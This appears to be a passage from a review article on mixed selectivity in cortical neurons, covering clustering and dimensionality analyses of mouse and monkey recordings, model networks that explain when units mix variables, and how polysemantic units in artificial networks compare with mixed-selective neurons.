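Researchers look for groups of neurons by plotting each one as a point whose coordinates are its response profile, such as its average firing rate in each condition or its regression coefficient for each variable. They measure how clumped the points are and compare the result with the same measure on artificial data without clusters. This comparison is essential because a clustering algorithm will divide any set of points into groups, and an elongated cloud of points can look clumped at its ends.

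Two studies of rats reached opposite conclusions with tests of this kind. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, found no categories of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions about sights and sounds. Their test, PAIRS, measures the angles between each neuron's profile and those of its nearest neighbours. Clusters make these angles smaller than they would be if the profiles were scattered at random.

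Hirokawa and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, found distinct classes of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. Their rats performed a task that combined perceptual and value-based decisions, and some neurons tracked confidence or reward. They used ePAIRS, a version of the test that compares the data with an elongated random cloud instead of a round one. It is less likely to find clusters that aren't there, so a laxer test probably doesn't explain why they found classes and Raposo and colleagues didn't. But the studies differed in brain area and task, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

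*Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, an article in The Transmitter, reports that a 2023 conference session on the question failed to settle it. In the article, the statistician Liam Paninski argues that recording with a single electrode can favour specialized cells, because it may overlook quieter neighbours that respond to a range of stimuli. Clustering tests can err the other way and miss real clusters. Kaufman and colleagues warn that these tests quickly lose statistical power as the number of dimensions grows, so a negative result means little unless researchers show that the test could have detected clusters.

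### One task across the mouse cortex

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) reduced these differences by applying the same analysis to many regions during the same task. They used recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice in a standard way. A mouse saw a stimulus on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. In each block of trials, the stimulus appeared on one side 80% of the time, so the mouse could learn which side to expect.

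The first version of the study covers 13,733 neurons in 43 cortical regions, and later versions cover more than 14,000. Posani and colleagues described each neuron with eight numbers, one each for the side and contrast of the stimulus, the block, the mouse's choice, the outcome, wheel speed, whisking and licking. They got these numbers by fitting a regression that predicted the neuron's firing from moment to moment, then summing each variable's effect over the trial. The regression explained 16% of the variance in activity on average. They excluded neurons whose firing the regression predicted poorly, because many of these may not encode any of the eight variables.

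The clustering test had three steps:

1. An algorithm called *k*-means divided the neurons of a region into groups with similar profiles.
2. A silhouette score compared each neuron's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The score is high when groups are compact and far apart.
3. The researchers repeated both steps on random points from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same mean, covariance and number of neurons, and measured how far the real score exceeded the random ones.

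The third step changed the result for part of the anterior cingulate cortex. The *k*-means algorithm found one group of neurons there that seemed to follow whisking and another that combined the side of the stimulus with the mouse's choice. The random clouds scored just as well as the real data, so the apparent groups were not evidence of categories.

Only the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex, and the upper-limb area of the primary somatosensory cortex passed the test after a correction for multiple comparisons. Clustering also weakened from sensory to cognitive regions, with a correlation of −0.63 between the clustering score and a region's position in a hierarchy derived from anatomical connections. Using average firing rates in 16 conditions instead of regression coefficients gave almost the same correlation, −0.62.

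Posani and colleagues tested only about 20 of the 43 regions for clustering, because they required at least 50 suitable neurons per region. Several other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex were tested but didn't pass, so even primary sensory areas were not consistently categorical. The strict significance threshold also makes weak clusters easy to miss. For the same degree of clustering, the score tends to rise with the number of neurons, which makes regions with different sample sizes harder to compare.

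In the primary visual cortex, two of the five groups of neurons mainly followed the block and two mainly followed whisking. Only the fifth involved the visual stimulus, and it mixed the stimulus's side and contrast with the mouse's choice. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the Zuckerman Institute's press release about the work, nevertheless describes neurons in the primary sensory areas as specialized. The five groups differ greatly from the edge detectors that Hubel and Wiesel made famous, though a task with a single type of stimulus could hardly have revealed such cells.

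Posani and colleagues also pooled neurons from neighbouring regions that had shown no significant clustering individually. The pooled somatomotor regions formed clusters, as did a group of regions along the midline, but the pooled prefrontal regions did not. Larger samples make clusters easier to detect, which may partly explain the new clusters. The clusters are also consistent with regions differing from one another while each contains a broad range of neurons.

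Anne Churchland, who helped produce the recordings, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain is easier to build because axons don't have to reach precise targets. If so, varied selectivity could be common even where it doesn't improve computation.

### Two measures that gave different trends

Posani and colleagues also asked how the 16 conditions were arranged in activity space. The conditions combined four variables with two values each: the side of the stimulus, its contrast, the block, and whether the mouse was whisking. Their first measure, the participation ratio, takes the variance *λᵢ* along each principal direction of the activity and calculates

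PR = (Σ*λᵢ*)² / Σ*λᵢ*².

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, although three axes are still needed to locate the points. The measure therefore gives little weight to low-variance directions, which a readout may still be able to use.

The participation ratio rose along the hierarchy (a correlation of 0.75) and was lower in regions with stronger clustering. Posani and colleagues derived an upper limit that links the two. For *M* conditions and *k* randomly placed clusters, with *σ* measuring the spread of neurons within a cluster, the limit is

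PRₘₐₓ = *Mk*(1 + *σ*²)² / [1 + *M* + *k*(1 + *σ*²)²].

With 16 conditions and four clusters, it is about 3.0 when the neurons in each cluster are identical and 7.8 when *σ* = 1, so diversity within clusters can raise dimensionality considerably. Across regions, the predicted limits and measured ratios had a correlation of 0.72, and the measured values were close to the limits on average.

The second measure was a form of shattering dimensionality, defined as the fraction of dichotomies that a trained linear readout can decode with at least 65% accuracy. Bernardi and colleagues instead averaged the accuracy across dichotomies. Posani and colleagues first merged conditions that a readout couldn't tell apart, which left from 5 distinct conditions in the nose area of the somatosensory cortex to all 16 in the secondary motor cortex. In almost every region, the readout then reached 65% accuracy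 on about 90% or more of the dichotomies tested.

Regions that all score near the maximum can still differ in flexibility, because the score measures how freely a readout can divide the conditions a region distinguishes, not how many it distinguishes. Five conditions allow only 15 dichotomies, while 16 allow 32,767.

A high score also does not prove that neurons mix variables nonlinearly, as the undistorted cube showed earlier. Without noise, a readout fitted by least squares would pass the 65% criterion on 31 of the cube's 35 balanced dichotomies, for a score of 0.89. This example shows that the threshold is lenient, though the figure may differ for the mouse data, which are noisier and often include more conditions.

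The regression has no interaction terms, so it models each neuron's response as a sum of separate effects. Its coefficients show how varied the neurons are, but not how nonlinear their responses are. Comparing the data with simulated additive populations with matched noise, like those of Bernardi and colleagues, would better test whether the separability in each region requires nonlinear mixing.

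#### From "always high-dimensional" to "highly separable"

A revised version of *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* kept its original title, although its abstract claimed a non-categorical, high-dimensional code only above the lower levels of the hierarchy. The article published in *Nature* in July 2026 is called "highly separable" instead.

Posani (2026), *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, an abstract for a talk that April, again reports that, across 43 regions and more than 14,000 units, neurons form categories in a few primary sensory areas. It puts more emphasis on separability, which it attributes to the diversity of neurons. It states that separability reaches its maximum in every region only after accounting for the information the region encodes. The new title fits the measurements better, because the participation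 ratio varied along the hierarchy while separability stayed high throughout.

### Counting neurons with an interaction

Other studies test individual neurons directly for nonlinear mixing, and the proportions they report vary widely. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, by Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), compared two areas of the monkey cortex in the location-matching task described earlier. In 8.7% of prefrontal neurons and 4.4% of parietal neurons, location preference depended on whether the square came first or second.

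Prefrontal neurons were also more selective overall, which could have produced the difference between the areas. When Dang, Li and colleagues resampled the neurons so that both areas had the same proportion with pure selectivity, the gap shrank but remained significant. With that proportion set to the prefrontal level, 8.6% of prefrontal and 6.6% of parietal neurons had mixed selectivity. At the parietal level, the shares were 6.2% and 4.5%. The test has a false-positive rate of 5%, so the parietal share of 4.5% is no higher than chance, and both prefrontal shares are only modestly above it.

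In *From sensory to perceptual manifolds*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found far more mixing in V2, a visual area that receives much of the primary visual cortex's output. They reanalysed recordings of 93 neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys watched dots move in opposite directions on either side of an invisible border, which created the illusion of a contour tilted left or right. The monkeys reported the tilt with an eye movement and were over 90% accurate when all the dots moved coherently.

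The eight stimuli combined three features with two values each: horizontal or vertical motion, an outward or inward arrangement, and a clockwise-like or anticlockwise-like arrangement. Changing any one feature reversed the tilt. If each feature is coded as +1 or −1, the tilt is the product *xyz*, a three-way version of exclusive-or, so no weighted sum of the features can identify it.

A linear readout of the V2 neurons identified the tilt about as accurately as it identified each feature. Ma and colleagues describe an expansion from a three-dimensional sensory code to a seven-dimensional perceptual one. The extra dimensions correspond to the products *xy*, *xz*, *yz* and *xyz*. Seven is the maximum for eight conditions, not counting the offset from the origin.

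Summing features rotates a flat sheet of stimuli in activity space, and a nonlinear response bends the sheet. In the model, neither change alone separates the exclusive-or groups, but combining them does. The combination, called a twist, turns opposite edges of the sheet in different directions and lifts the corners off the plane.

Information about the tilt appeared around 30 milliseconds after information about the features. Ma and colleagues suggest that V2 needs this time to form the new dimension. Feedback from higher areas could cause a similar delay, so the timing doesn't show that V2 computes the tilt by itself.

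| Area in monkeys | Variables tested | Neurons with nonlinear mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | Location of a square; first or second | 35 of 404 (8.7%) |
| Posterior parietal cortex | Location of a square; first or second | 29 of 654 (4.4%) |
| Lateral intraparietal area | Learned category; eye movement | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| V2 | Three features of moving dots | 93 of 93 (100%) |

The third row comes from the reanalysis by Johnston and colleagues discussed earlier. The sample in the second row includes neurons from the lateral intraparietal area, which is part of the posterior parietal cortex, so recording in different parts of the brain can't alone explain the contrast between the two rows. The studies also used different variables, tasks and numbers of trials, all of which affect how often an interaction reaches significance.

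The V2 figure also depends on the choice of variables, since a neuron that responds only to tilt would count as pure if tilt were the variable. Counts of nonlinear neurons can't provide a ranking of areas by flexibility unless the variables are comparable across areas.

Estimates of how common mixed neurons are also depend on the form of the statistical model. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study of the medial entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation, that used a model with fewer assumptions about how neurons respond to position, head direction and running speed. The study found mixed selectivity in many more cells than earlier work had reported.

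### Movements and tasks that the surveys leave out

An animal's movements can make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Suppose a mouse leans left in blocks where the stimulus usually appears on the left, and a neuron responds only to posture. If the experimenter doesn't measure posture, the neuron will seem to respond to the block. If the mouse also shifts its weight before choosing, the same neuron will seem to respond to both the block and the choice.

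Posani and colleagues reduced this risk by including wheel speed, whisking and licking. They left out paw movements, overall body movement and pupil size because many sessions lacked those measurements. Some of the variety they found could therefore come from movements they didn't track. They could also have missed mixing with variables other than the eight they included.

The mice performed one fairly simple task and were often overtrained on it. Posani and colleagues accept that recordings from several complex tasks might reveal more clusters, as work with some model networks suggests. Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior scientists, told The Transmitter that neurons might also respond differently in emotional, real-world situations, when neuromodulators (chemicals that alter the activity of whole circuits) have a greater effect.

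### Whether the cortex compresses or expands

The mouse survey found that dimensionality rises from sensory to cognitive regions. Barrett and Miller (2026) argue in *Categorization is ‘baked’ into the brain* that signals lose dimensions as they travel in this direction. They first note that the primary visual, auditory and touch areas contain many small, sparsely connected pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. These neurons become fewer, larger and more densely connected towards the limbic areas, which help regulate the body.

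In their account, this arrangement compresses detailed sensory signals into summaries that matter for behaviour, discarding information as a map organized by the layout of the retina gradually gives way to one organized by meaning. *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex* (Brincat, Siegel and colleagues, 2018) offers some support, with recordings from six cortical areas in monkeys sorting visual stimuli into categories. Neural activity became steadily more categorical across the areas and most so in the prefrontal cortex, while its dimensionality fell.

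Human brain imaging suggests the opposite. *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* measured how many dimensions were needed to reproduce the pattern of similarities among brain responses to 33 images. The number was relatively low in early visual areas and substantially higher in frontal and parietal networks. But imaging averages over many neurons, so it can miss fine distinctions encoded by individual cells in early visual areas.

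The conflict is partly about the direction in which signals travel. Barrett and Miller hold that feedback signals run from the limbic areas to the sensory areas and expand in dimensionality on the way. *Predictions enable top-down pattern separation in the macaque face-processing hierarchy* reports an effect of this kind. When a cue helped monkeys predict which face would appear, activity in lower face areas became higher-dimensional and the patterns for different faces became easier to separate. Recorded activity combines feedforward and feedback effects, so its dimensionality reflects both.

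Compression and nonlinear mixing can also apply to different information. An area may discard most of the detail in an image and then combine what remains with the rule, the context and the planned action, as Fusi and colleagues proposed in 2016. Earl Miller co-wrote both that proposal and the 2026 case for compression. The mouse survey could detect combinations of task variables, but its stimuli differed only in side and contrast, so it could hardly measure how much visual detail the cortex discards. Natural images might produce much higher dimensionality in the primary visual cortex than this task did.

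*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* describes estimating high-dimensional activity from noisy responses as a major statistical challenge, particularly when a recording contains more neurons than trials.

Even a perfect recording would yield three different numbers, which Perich (2026) distinguishes in *Dimensionality*: the number of recorded neurons, the number of straight axes needed to contain their activity (the embedding dimensionality), and the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface that the activity forms (the intrinsic dimensionality). For example, a folded paper crane needs three axes to contain it, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on the paper.

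Grid cells in the rat entorhinal cortex, which fire when the animal is at regularly spaced locations, illustrate the difference between embedding and intrinsic dimensions. In recordings of more than 100 of these cells, activity occupied about six embedding dimensions but formed the surface of a doughnut, which has only two intrinsic dimensions. Perich points out that two coordinates are enough to decode where the animal is, while the doughnut's shape in the larger space affects how downstream areas can read the activity. Embedding dimensionality matters more for a linear readout, because nonlinear mixing can bend a two-dimensional surface into additional dimensions without adding intrinsic ones.

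## Model networks that show when units mix variables

A brain's wiring, energy limits and training all shape its neurons at once, so researchers can't tell from a recording which of them made a neuron mix variables. In a simulated network, they can change one of these and hold the others fixed. They can therefore show that a particular cause is enough to produce mixing or separation, but not that it operates in the cortex.

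### Learning on top of random wiring

Random connections produce nonlinear mixed neurons without any learning. In *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017) tested whether random connections produce the same amount of mixing as found in 90 of the neurons that Warden and Miller had recorded. The analysis covered the last 900 milliseconds of the second delay, when the monkey knew both objects and the task.

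Of these neurons, 77 had a main effect: their average firing rate differed between the values of at least one variable. In another test, 46 had a significant interaction, and all but one of those also had a main effect. Lindsay and colleagues then measured how unevenly each neuron's activity was spread over the 24 conditions by dividing the variance of its 24 average rates by their mean. The average score was 1.1, whereas a neuron that fired in only one condition would have scored about 120. The neurons' preferences were also slightly clustered, with a score of 186, compared with about −23 for shuffled data and 707 for an artificial population with three distinct groups.

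The model had ten groups of input neurons, one for each of the two tasks, four first objects and four second objects. Three groups were active on any trial, one per variable. Each of 90 model prefrontal neurons received input from about a quarter of the input neurons, with random positive weights, and passed the weighted sum through an S-shaped function. Lindsay and colleagues set the noise to match the recordings, then varied the threshold and the spread of the weights. No setting reproduced every measure. When the model had the right number of neurons with main effects, it had too few with interactions, and its activity was too evenly spread and too weakly clustered.

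They then added a simple form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. For each model neuron, they increased by 20% the weights from the three input groups that drove it most strongly, then rescaled all its weights to keep the total constant. After six rounds, the model came close to the recordings on clustering, the spread of activity across conditions, trial-to-trial noise and the types of selectivity.

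| Neurons with | Recordings | Model after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | 36% | 25% |
| Interactions only | 1% | 4% |
| Both | 50% | 54% |
| Neither | 13% | 16% |

Strengthening a neuron's strongest inputs makes it more mixed, as an example with two inputs shows. If changing the object adds 4 to the neuron's total input and changing the rule adds 1, the four conditions give totals of 0, 1, 4 and 5. A threshold between 1 and 4 makes the neuron respond to the object alone, and only fairly large noise disturbs that response. A threshold between 4 and 5 makes it respond to a single combination, but a little noise destroys the distinction. If learning raises the effect of the rule to 3, the totals become 0, 3, 4 and 7, and the response to the combination now has the wider margin. With random weights, one variable has more than twice the effect of the other in 59% of such neurons,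 which favours selectivity for one variable. Learning often evens out the two effects, so interactions that noise had hidden become reliable.

Lindsay and colleagues also tried a learning rule that always strengthened inputs from all three variables. Nearly every model neuron eventually showed an interaction between variables. After six rounds of learning, a readout identified combinations of variables with 83% accuracy, compared with 70.5% under the simpler rule. But the simpler rule fitted the recordings better, so the prefrontal neurons were less mixed than an easily described learning rule could have made them. This counts against the idea that learning maximizes mixing. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that limiting selectivity for one task may keep the network flexible for others.

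The good fit is weaker evidence about how the mixing arose, because Lindsay and colleagues chose the number of strengthened groups and the number of rounds to match these recordings, and they had no recordings of the same monkeys before training. Their model predicts that both interactions and clusters increase as an animal learns. Dang and colleagues found that nonlinear mixing emerged with training, but Wójcik and colleagues found that the variety of mixtures shrank in their monkeys. The model also has no recurrent connections and receives both objects at the same time, so it can't show how selectivity develops during a trial.

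### Why separate units can cost less

The need to save energy can instead push a network towards units that each follow one variable. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, traced this effect to the fact that firing rates can't be negative. A neuron that signals both increases and decreases in a variable needs a baseline rate to decrease from, and a higher baseline uses more energy.

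Let *x* and *y* be independent variables that each range from −1 to 1 with an average of 0. A pure neuron that fires at *x* + 1 never has a negative firing rate. A mixed neuron that follows 0.8*x* − 0.6*y* has the same variance, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, but its signal can fall to −1.4, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. If energy is the average squared firing rate, the baseline adds 1 to the pure neuron's energy use and 1.96 to the mixed neuron's. Whittington and colleagues proved that, if the total variance is fixed, the linear codes that use the least energy for independent variables of this kind contain only single-variable neurons.

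Whittington and colleagues then trained networks on inputs that scrambled six independent variables. In networks with one hidden layer, the hidden units separated the variables when their activity couldn't be negative and training penalized both activity and large weights, but stayed mixed if any one of these constraints was removed. Encouraging sparse activity instead did not separate the variables. In deeper networks whose inputs were distorted by cubing, the early layers stayed mixed and the later layers separated the variables. The researchers suggest that the early layers have to undo the distortion, which takes nonlinear computation, before separate units incur a smaller penalty.

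A corrected version of the paper narrows its theorem about networks that must reconstruct scrambled data. The theorem is false without the assumption that each neuron's rate is a linear function of the variables, which the original proof didn't state. In the correction's counterexample, two variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and four neurons signal the positive and negative parts of the variables' scaled sum and difference. All four mix both variables, yet together they use half the energy of the best linear code with equally large readout weights, because none of them needs a baseline.

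Four pure neurons could do the same for the positive and negative parts of *x* and *y* themselves. They would use the same energy and need equally large readout weights, so saving energy is no reason to prefer either kind of unit in this example. When neurons can respond nonlinearly, the argument for separate units depends on how trained networks behave, and those networks may separate variables for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

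### Which combinations occur

The argument about baselines assumes that both variables can take their extreme values at the same time. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that this assumption decides the outcome. For two uncorrelated variables with an average of 0, replacing a pair of pure neurons with a mixed one saves energy when

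*b*² < *b*₁² + *b*₂²,

where *b* is the baseline the mixed neuron needs, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the baselines of the pure neurons that carry its two parts. If the two parts can reach their lowest values together, *b* equals *b*₁ + *b*₂ and mixing always costs more. If they can't, *b* may be small enough for mixing to win.

Suppose *x* and *y* can each be −1, 0 or 1. A separate code uses two neurons that fire at *x* + 1 and *y* + 1. A mixed code uses (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2, each plus the smallest baseline that keeps the firing rate from going negative. Dividing by √2 makes the mixed code a rotation of the separate code, with the same total variance and equally large readout weights, so only the baselines can make one code use less energy than the other. In the table, all the combinations that occur are equally common.

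| Combinations that occur | Energy from variance | Separate code, total | Mixed code, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1.33 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| All except (0, 0) | 1.50 | 3.50 | 5.50 |
| All except the four corners | 0.80 | 2.80 | 1.80 |

The corners are the four combinations in which neither variable is 0. With the corners present, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* can each fall to −2, so each mixed neuron needs a baseline of √2, and the two baselines together add a penalty of 4. The pure neurons' baselines add a penalty of 2. Without the corners, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* never fall below −1, so the mixed neurons' baselines add a penalty of only 1. The pure neurons' penalty stays at 2 because *x* and *y* can each still reach −1.

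Tye and colleagues' observation that mixed neurons use more energy when activity can't fall below zero therefore holds only if enough different extreme combinations occur. How often they occur makes no difference in this example, and even a combination that comes up once in a million trials forces the mixed neurons to keep their high baseline. Dorrell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the network reconstruct both variables perfectly. When they let it make errors, it ignored very rare combinations.

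The example shows that a network can learn to mix variables to save energy without becoming more flexible. The mixed neurons are linear, so they do not expand the range of tasks a linear readout can perform.

#### Tests in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues derived exact conditions for linear codes, which also account for correlations, and tested the general pattern in nonlinear networks. One network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When region and position varied independently and all combinations occurred, the hidden units separated the two variables, but only if activity couldn't be negative and training penalized activity and weights. Removing corner combinations from the training data made the units mix the variables, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations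 that left every combination possible also caused less mixing than removing corner combinations, even when the mutual information between the two variables was the same.

Signals that change over time follow the same pattern. The signals cos *t* and cos 2*t* are never both −1, because cos 2*t* is 1 whenever cos *t* is −1. This leaves one corner of their joint range empty, and the recurrent networks that Dorrell and colleagues trained to produce both signals mixed them. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the signals came arbitrarily close to every combination of values over time, and the networks kept them separate.

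Dorrell and colleagues used this principle to explain two seemingly conflicting recordings of grid cells in rodents. In one experiment, the grid cells' firing locations shifted towards rewards, so the cells mixed reward with position. In the other, the grid pattern rotated but the cells continued to signal position alone. Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to periods in the second experiment when rewards were placed randomly, so any combination of reward and position could occur. In the first experiment, the possible reward locations stayed fixed for the day. An earlier proposal by Whittington and colleagues, that grid cells keep position separate from reward when the two are independent, doesn't explain the difference, because some places were more likely than others to hold a reward in both experiments.

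In a simulation, a recurrent network had to report its own position and its distance and direction from a reward. Its units kept the two kinds of information separate as the proportion of rooms with fixed rewards increased, and mixed them only when every room had fixed rewards. This explanation fits the recordings well, but Dorrell and colleagues developed it after the results were known. A stronger test would change only which combinations of variables could occur and record from the same animals before and after the change.

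Their simulations also reproduced the apparent mixing that unmeasured variables can cause. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination, and each of its units followed one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find units that seemed to mix them, because the units that followed the third object also varied with the positions of the other two.

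### Networks that learn many tasks

Other models vary the task the network performs. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) first passed five continuous variables through a network that mixed them nonlinearly. Only about 4% of its units were active at a time, and their activity had a participation ratio of about 190. A readout trained on half of the variables' range did much worse on the other half.

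Johnston and Fusi fed this activity into a second network, which learned a number of two-way classifications. Each classification divided the space of the five variables with a randomly oriented flat boundary, so it generally depended on several variables. After the network was trained on one classification, activity in the layer just before the output collapsed almost to a line. After training on two, it spread over a plane. Once the network had learned at least as many classifications as there were variables, it represented all five in a format that generalized to the untrained half of the range. This format also emerged when the classifications depended on context, when most of them were only loosely related to the five variables, and when the network learned by reinforcement.

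This geometry doesn't require single-variable units, because linear mixtures generalize just as well. Johnston and Fusi's result explains how training can untangle a code, but doesn't predict whether the individual neurons will be pure or mixed. The constraints on activity that Whittington and colleagues studied could separately determine which occurs, by making one rotation of the code require less energy than another.

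The collapse after a single classification resembles what happened in the monkeys that practised one exclusive-or rule for weeks, and in Wójcik and colleagues' network with a penalty on activity. Training on more tasks favours keeping more variables, but not necessarily nonlinear combinations of them, because classifying with a flat boundary in the space of the variables never requires exclusive-or.

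#### When conditions act as categories

Some networks instead have to identify each condition separately. Whittington and colleagues analysed this case for categories of which only one can be present at a time. They showed that when activity can't be negative and the readout weights have a fixed total size, the most efficient code uses units that each respond to a single category.

If the categories are the four combinations of two objects and two rules, each unit responds to one combination, such as object B under rule 2. Such a unit is fully specialized for one category, but it has nonlinear mixed selectivity for object and rule. The same pressure to save energy therefore produces pure units when the object and the rule are read out separately, and nonlinear mixed units when their combination is read out.

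This may partly explain why experiments on prefrontal cortex so often find mixing. Whittington and colleagues propose that an overtrained animal can solve a task with few trial types by recognizing the trial type, while a task that requires generalizing to new combinations should favour separate units. The proposal probably does not fully explain the recall and recognition experiment, because few neurons in that experiment responded to single trial types.

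Whole tasks can also act as categories, since an animal usually performs one at a time. Whittington and colleagues point to earlier recurrent networks trained on several tasks, in which units that couldn't have negative activity split into task-specific groups. They suggest that the same principle could explain why, in some animal experiments, different neurons become active in different tasks. Kaufman and colleagues note that such functional groups in the brain may or may not match differences in cell shape, gene expression or where the cells project. If they do match, a circuit could give the cells that carry particular information a special role.

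### Where the models stop applying

Whether units in these networks mix or separate variables depends on how the networks are set up and what task they perform. Randomly wired units mix variables from the start, to a degree that depends on their thresholds, and learning can increase the mixing. Penalizing activity can separate the same variables or combine them, depending on which combinations occur and what the readout has to report. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a brain area needs high dimensionality just because it contains mixed neurons, or that flexibility is unimportant there just because it contains pure ones.

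Applying the models to real cortex takes some care. The proofs about energy cover linear codes without noise, and they include the energy needed for firing and connection strength but not for building long connections or maintaining extra cells. Dorrell and colleagues list noise, sparse connections, anatomical constraints and additional computations among the factors still to study. Noise is especially important because it made highly mixed codes worthwhile in Johnston and colleagues' theory and hid the interactions in Lindsay and colleagues' random network. Cortical neurons also serve many behaviours that an experimenter never tests, so the set of combinations in one task may be a poor guide to the combinations that shaped the neurons.

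Large artificial networks depart from the assumptions in other ways. Penalties on weights are common in machine learning, but Whittington and colleagues note that penalties on activity are less common. Activity in many layers can also be negative, which removes the need for a baseline. Dorrell and colleagues' theorem requires more units than variables, but a language model may represent far more features than a layer has units. In that case, no code can give every feature its own unit, even if separate units would use little energy.

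## How polysemantic units differ from mixed-selective neurons

Interpretability researchers sometimes treat polysemanticity and mixed selectivity as the same thing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* gives "mixed selectivity" as the usual name for polysemanticity in neuroscience. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) titled their paper *What Causes Polysemanticity? An Alternative Origin Story of Mixed Selectivity from Incidental Causes*.

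In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues directly compare polysemantic units with mixed-selective neurons and advise against treating all units that respond to several features as the same. They say a useful comparison has to specify how often each feature is present, what kind of readout is available and what the network has to compute.

### Why units become polysemantic

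One cause of polysemanticity is a shortage of units. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small networks whose features they had defined themselves. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The output layer had to reconstruct every feature's value from a hidden layer with fewer units than there were features. A rectifier (ReLU) then set negative outputs to zero.

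Storing another feature reduces the error on inputs that contain it, but once the dimensions run out, it also interferes with the features already stored. Without the ReLU, the interference always outweighs the benefit, so the best network stores only as many features as it has hidden units. The ReLU can make extra features worth storing because it removes negative interference, and a small negative constant added before it removes weak positive interference too. Most of the remaining error arises when several features are present at once, which seldom happens if features are rare.

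The hidden units in these networks only added up their inputs. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to represent ten features with five hidden units, each with a ReLU. When features were common, many units represented one feature each. As features became rarer, more units became polysemantic, and some networks contained both kinds of unit. For each setting, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest error, so poor training probably doesn't explain the polysemantic units. They acknowledge that a network that only has to reproduce its input gains nothing from a ReLU in the hidden layer, which is a weakness of this design.

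Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features share dimensions in a related mathematical model. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the most important features each get their own dimension, the least important get none, and those in between may share. Sharing reduces the error only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance.

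Features that are usually absent have a high kurtosis. A feature that is either present, with probability *p*, or absent has a kurtosis of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 3. This exceeds 3 when the feature is present in less than about 21% or more than about 79% of inputs. A task variable with two equally common values has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. In this model, such variables would each get a whole dimension or none.

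#### Accidents of training

Features can also share a unit by accident, even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues traced this to random starting weights, which connect each feature slightly more strongly to one unit than to the others. Training strengthens the strongest connection, and a penalty on activity weakens the rest until the feature depends on a single unit. Noise in the units can have a similar effect.

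Two features have a 1 in *m* chance of starting with the same strongest unit in a layer of *m* units. If both push the unit's activity in the same direction, each causes errors in the output for the other, and training moves one of them off the unit. If they push in opposite directions, a ReLU at each output can separate them, so they can keep sharing the unit. About half of the pairs that start on the same unit push in opposite directions, so *n* features should produce roughly *n*²/(4*m*) pairs that keep sharing a unit. With 256 features, that is 64 pairs in a layer of 256 units and 4 pairs in a layer of 4,096.

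This sharing causes no errors as long as the two features never occur together. If they do, they cancel out and the output misses both. Training would therefore probably separate features that often occur together, which limits how much polysemanticity this mechanism can explain.

#### Features at an angle to the units

Rotating feature directions away from the units' axes can make units polysemantic even when no features overlap. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, each unit responds to both features, as in the linear mixed codes described earlier.

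In a layer without a nonlinearity, rotating the activity doesn't change the outputs if the next layer's weights reverse the rotation, so training doesn't favor lining features up with units. Where each unit has a ReLU, rotating the activity would change the outputs. Elhage and colleagues expect this to encourage features to line up with units, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

#### Telling the causes apart

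If rotation is the only cause of polysemanticity, some choice of axes gives every feature its own axis. This is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. Chance pairings of features in a unit should change whenever researchers retrain the network from new random weights. Pairings caused by a shortage of dimensions may be more consistent, because Elhage and colleagues found that features that don't occur together are especially likely to overlap.

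These tests require a list of the network's features, which researchers don't have for large trained networks. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in such a network. They note that Bereska and Gavves (2024) consider all three causes and adopt the shortage of dimensions as a working hypothesis.

It is hard to be certain what a unit responds to. Researchers often look for a common theme among the inputs that activate it most, but according to Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent themes about as often for random directions in activity space as for trained neurons.

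### Packing features into fewer dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found that one of their small networks packed five features into two hidden units. The features' directions form a pentagon, with neighboring directions 72 degrees apart. If every direction has a length of 1 and feature 1 points along the first unit's axis, that unit's responses to the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The second unit responds to every feature except the first.

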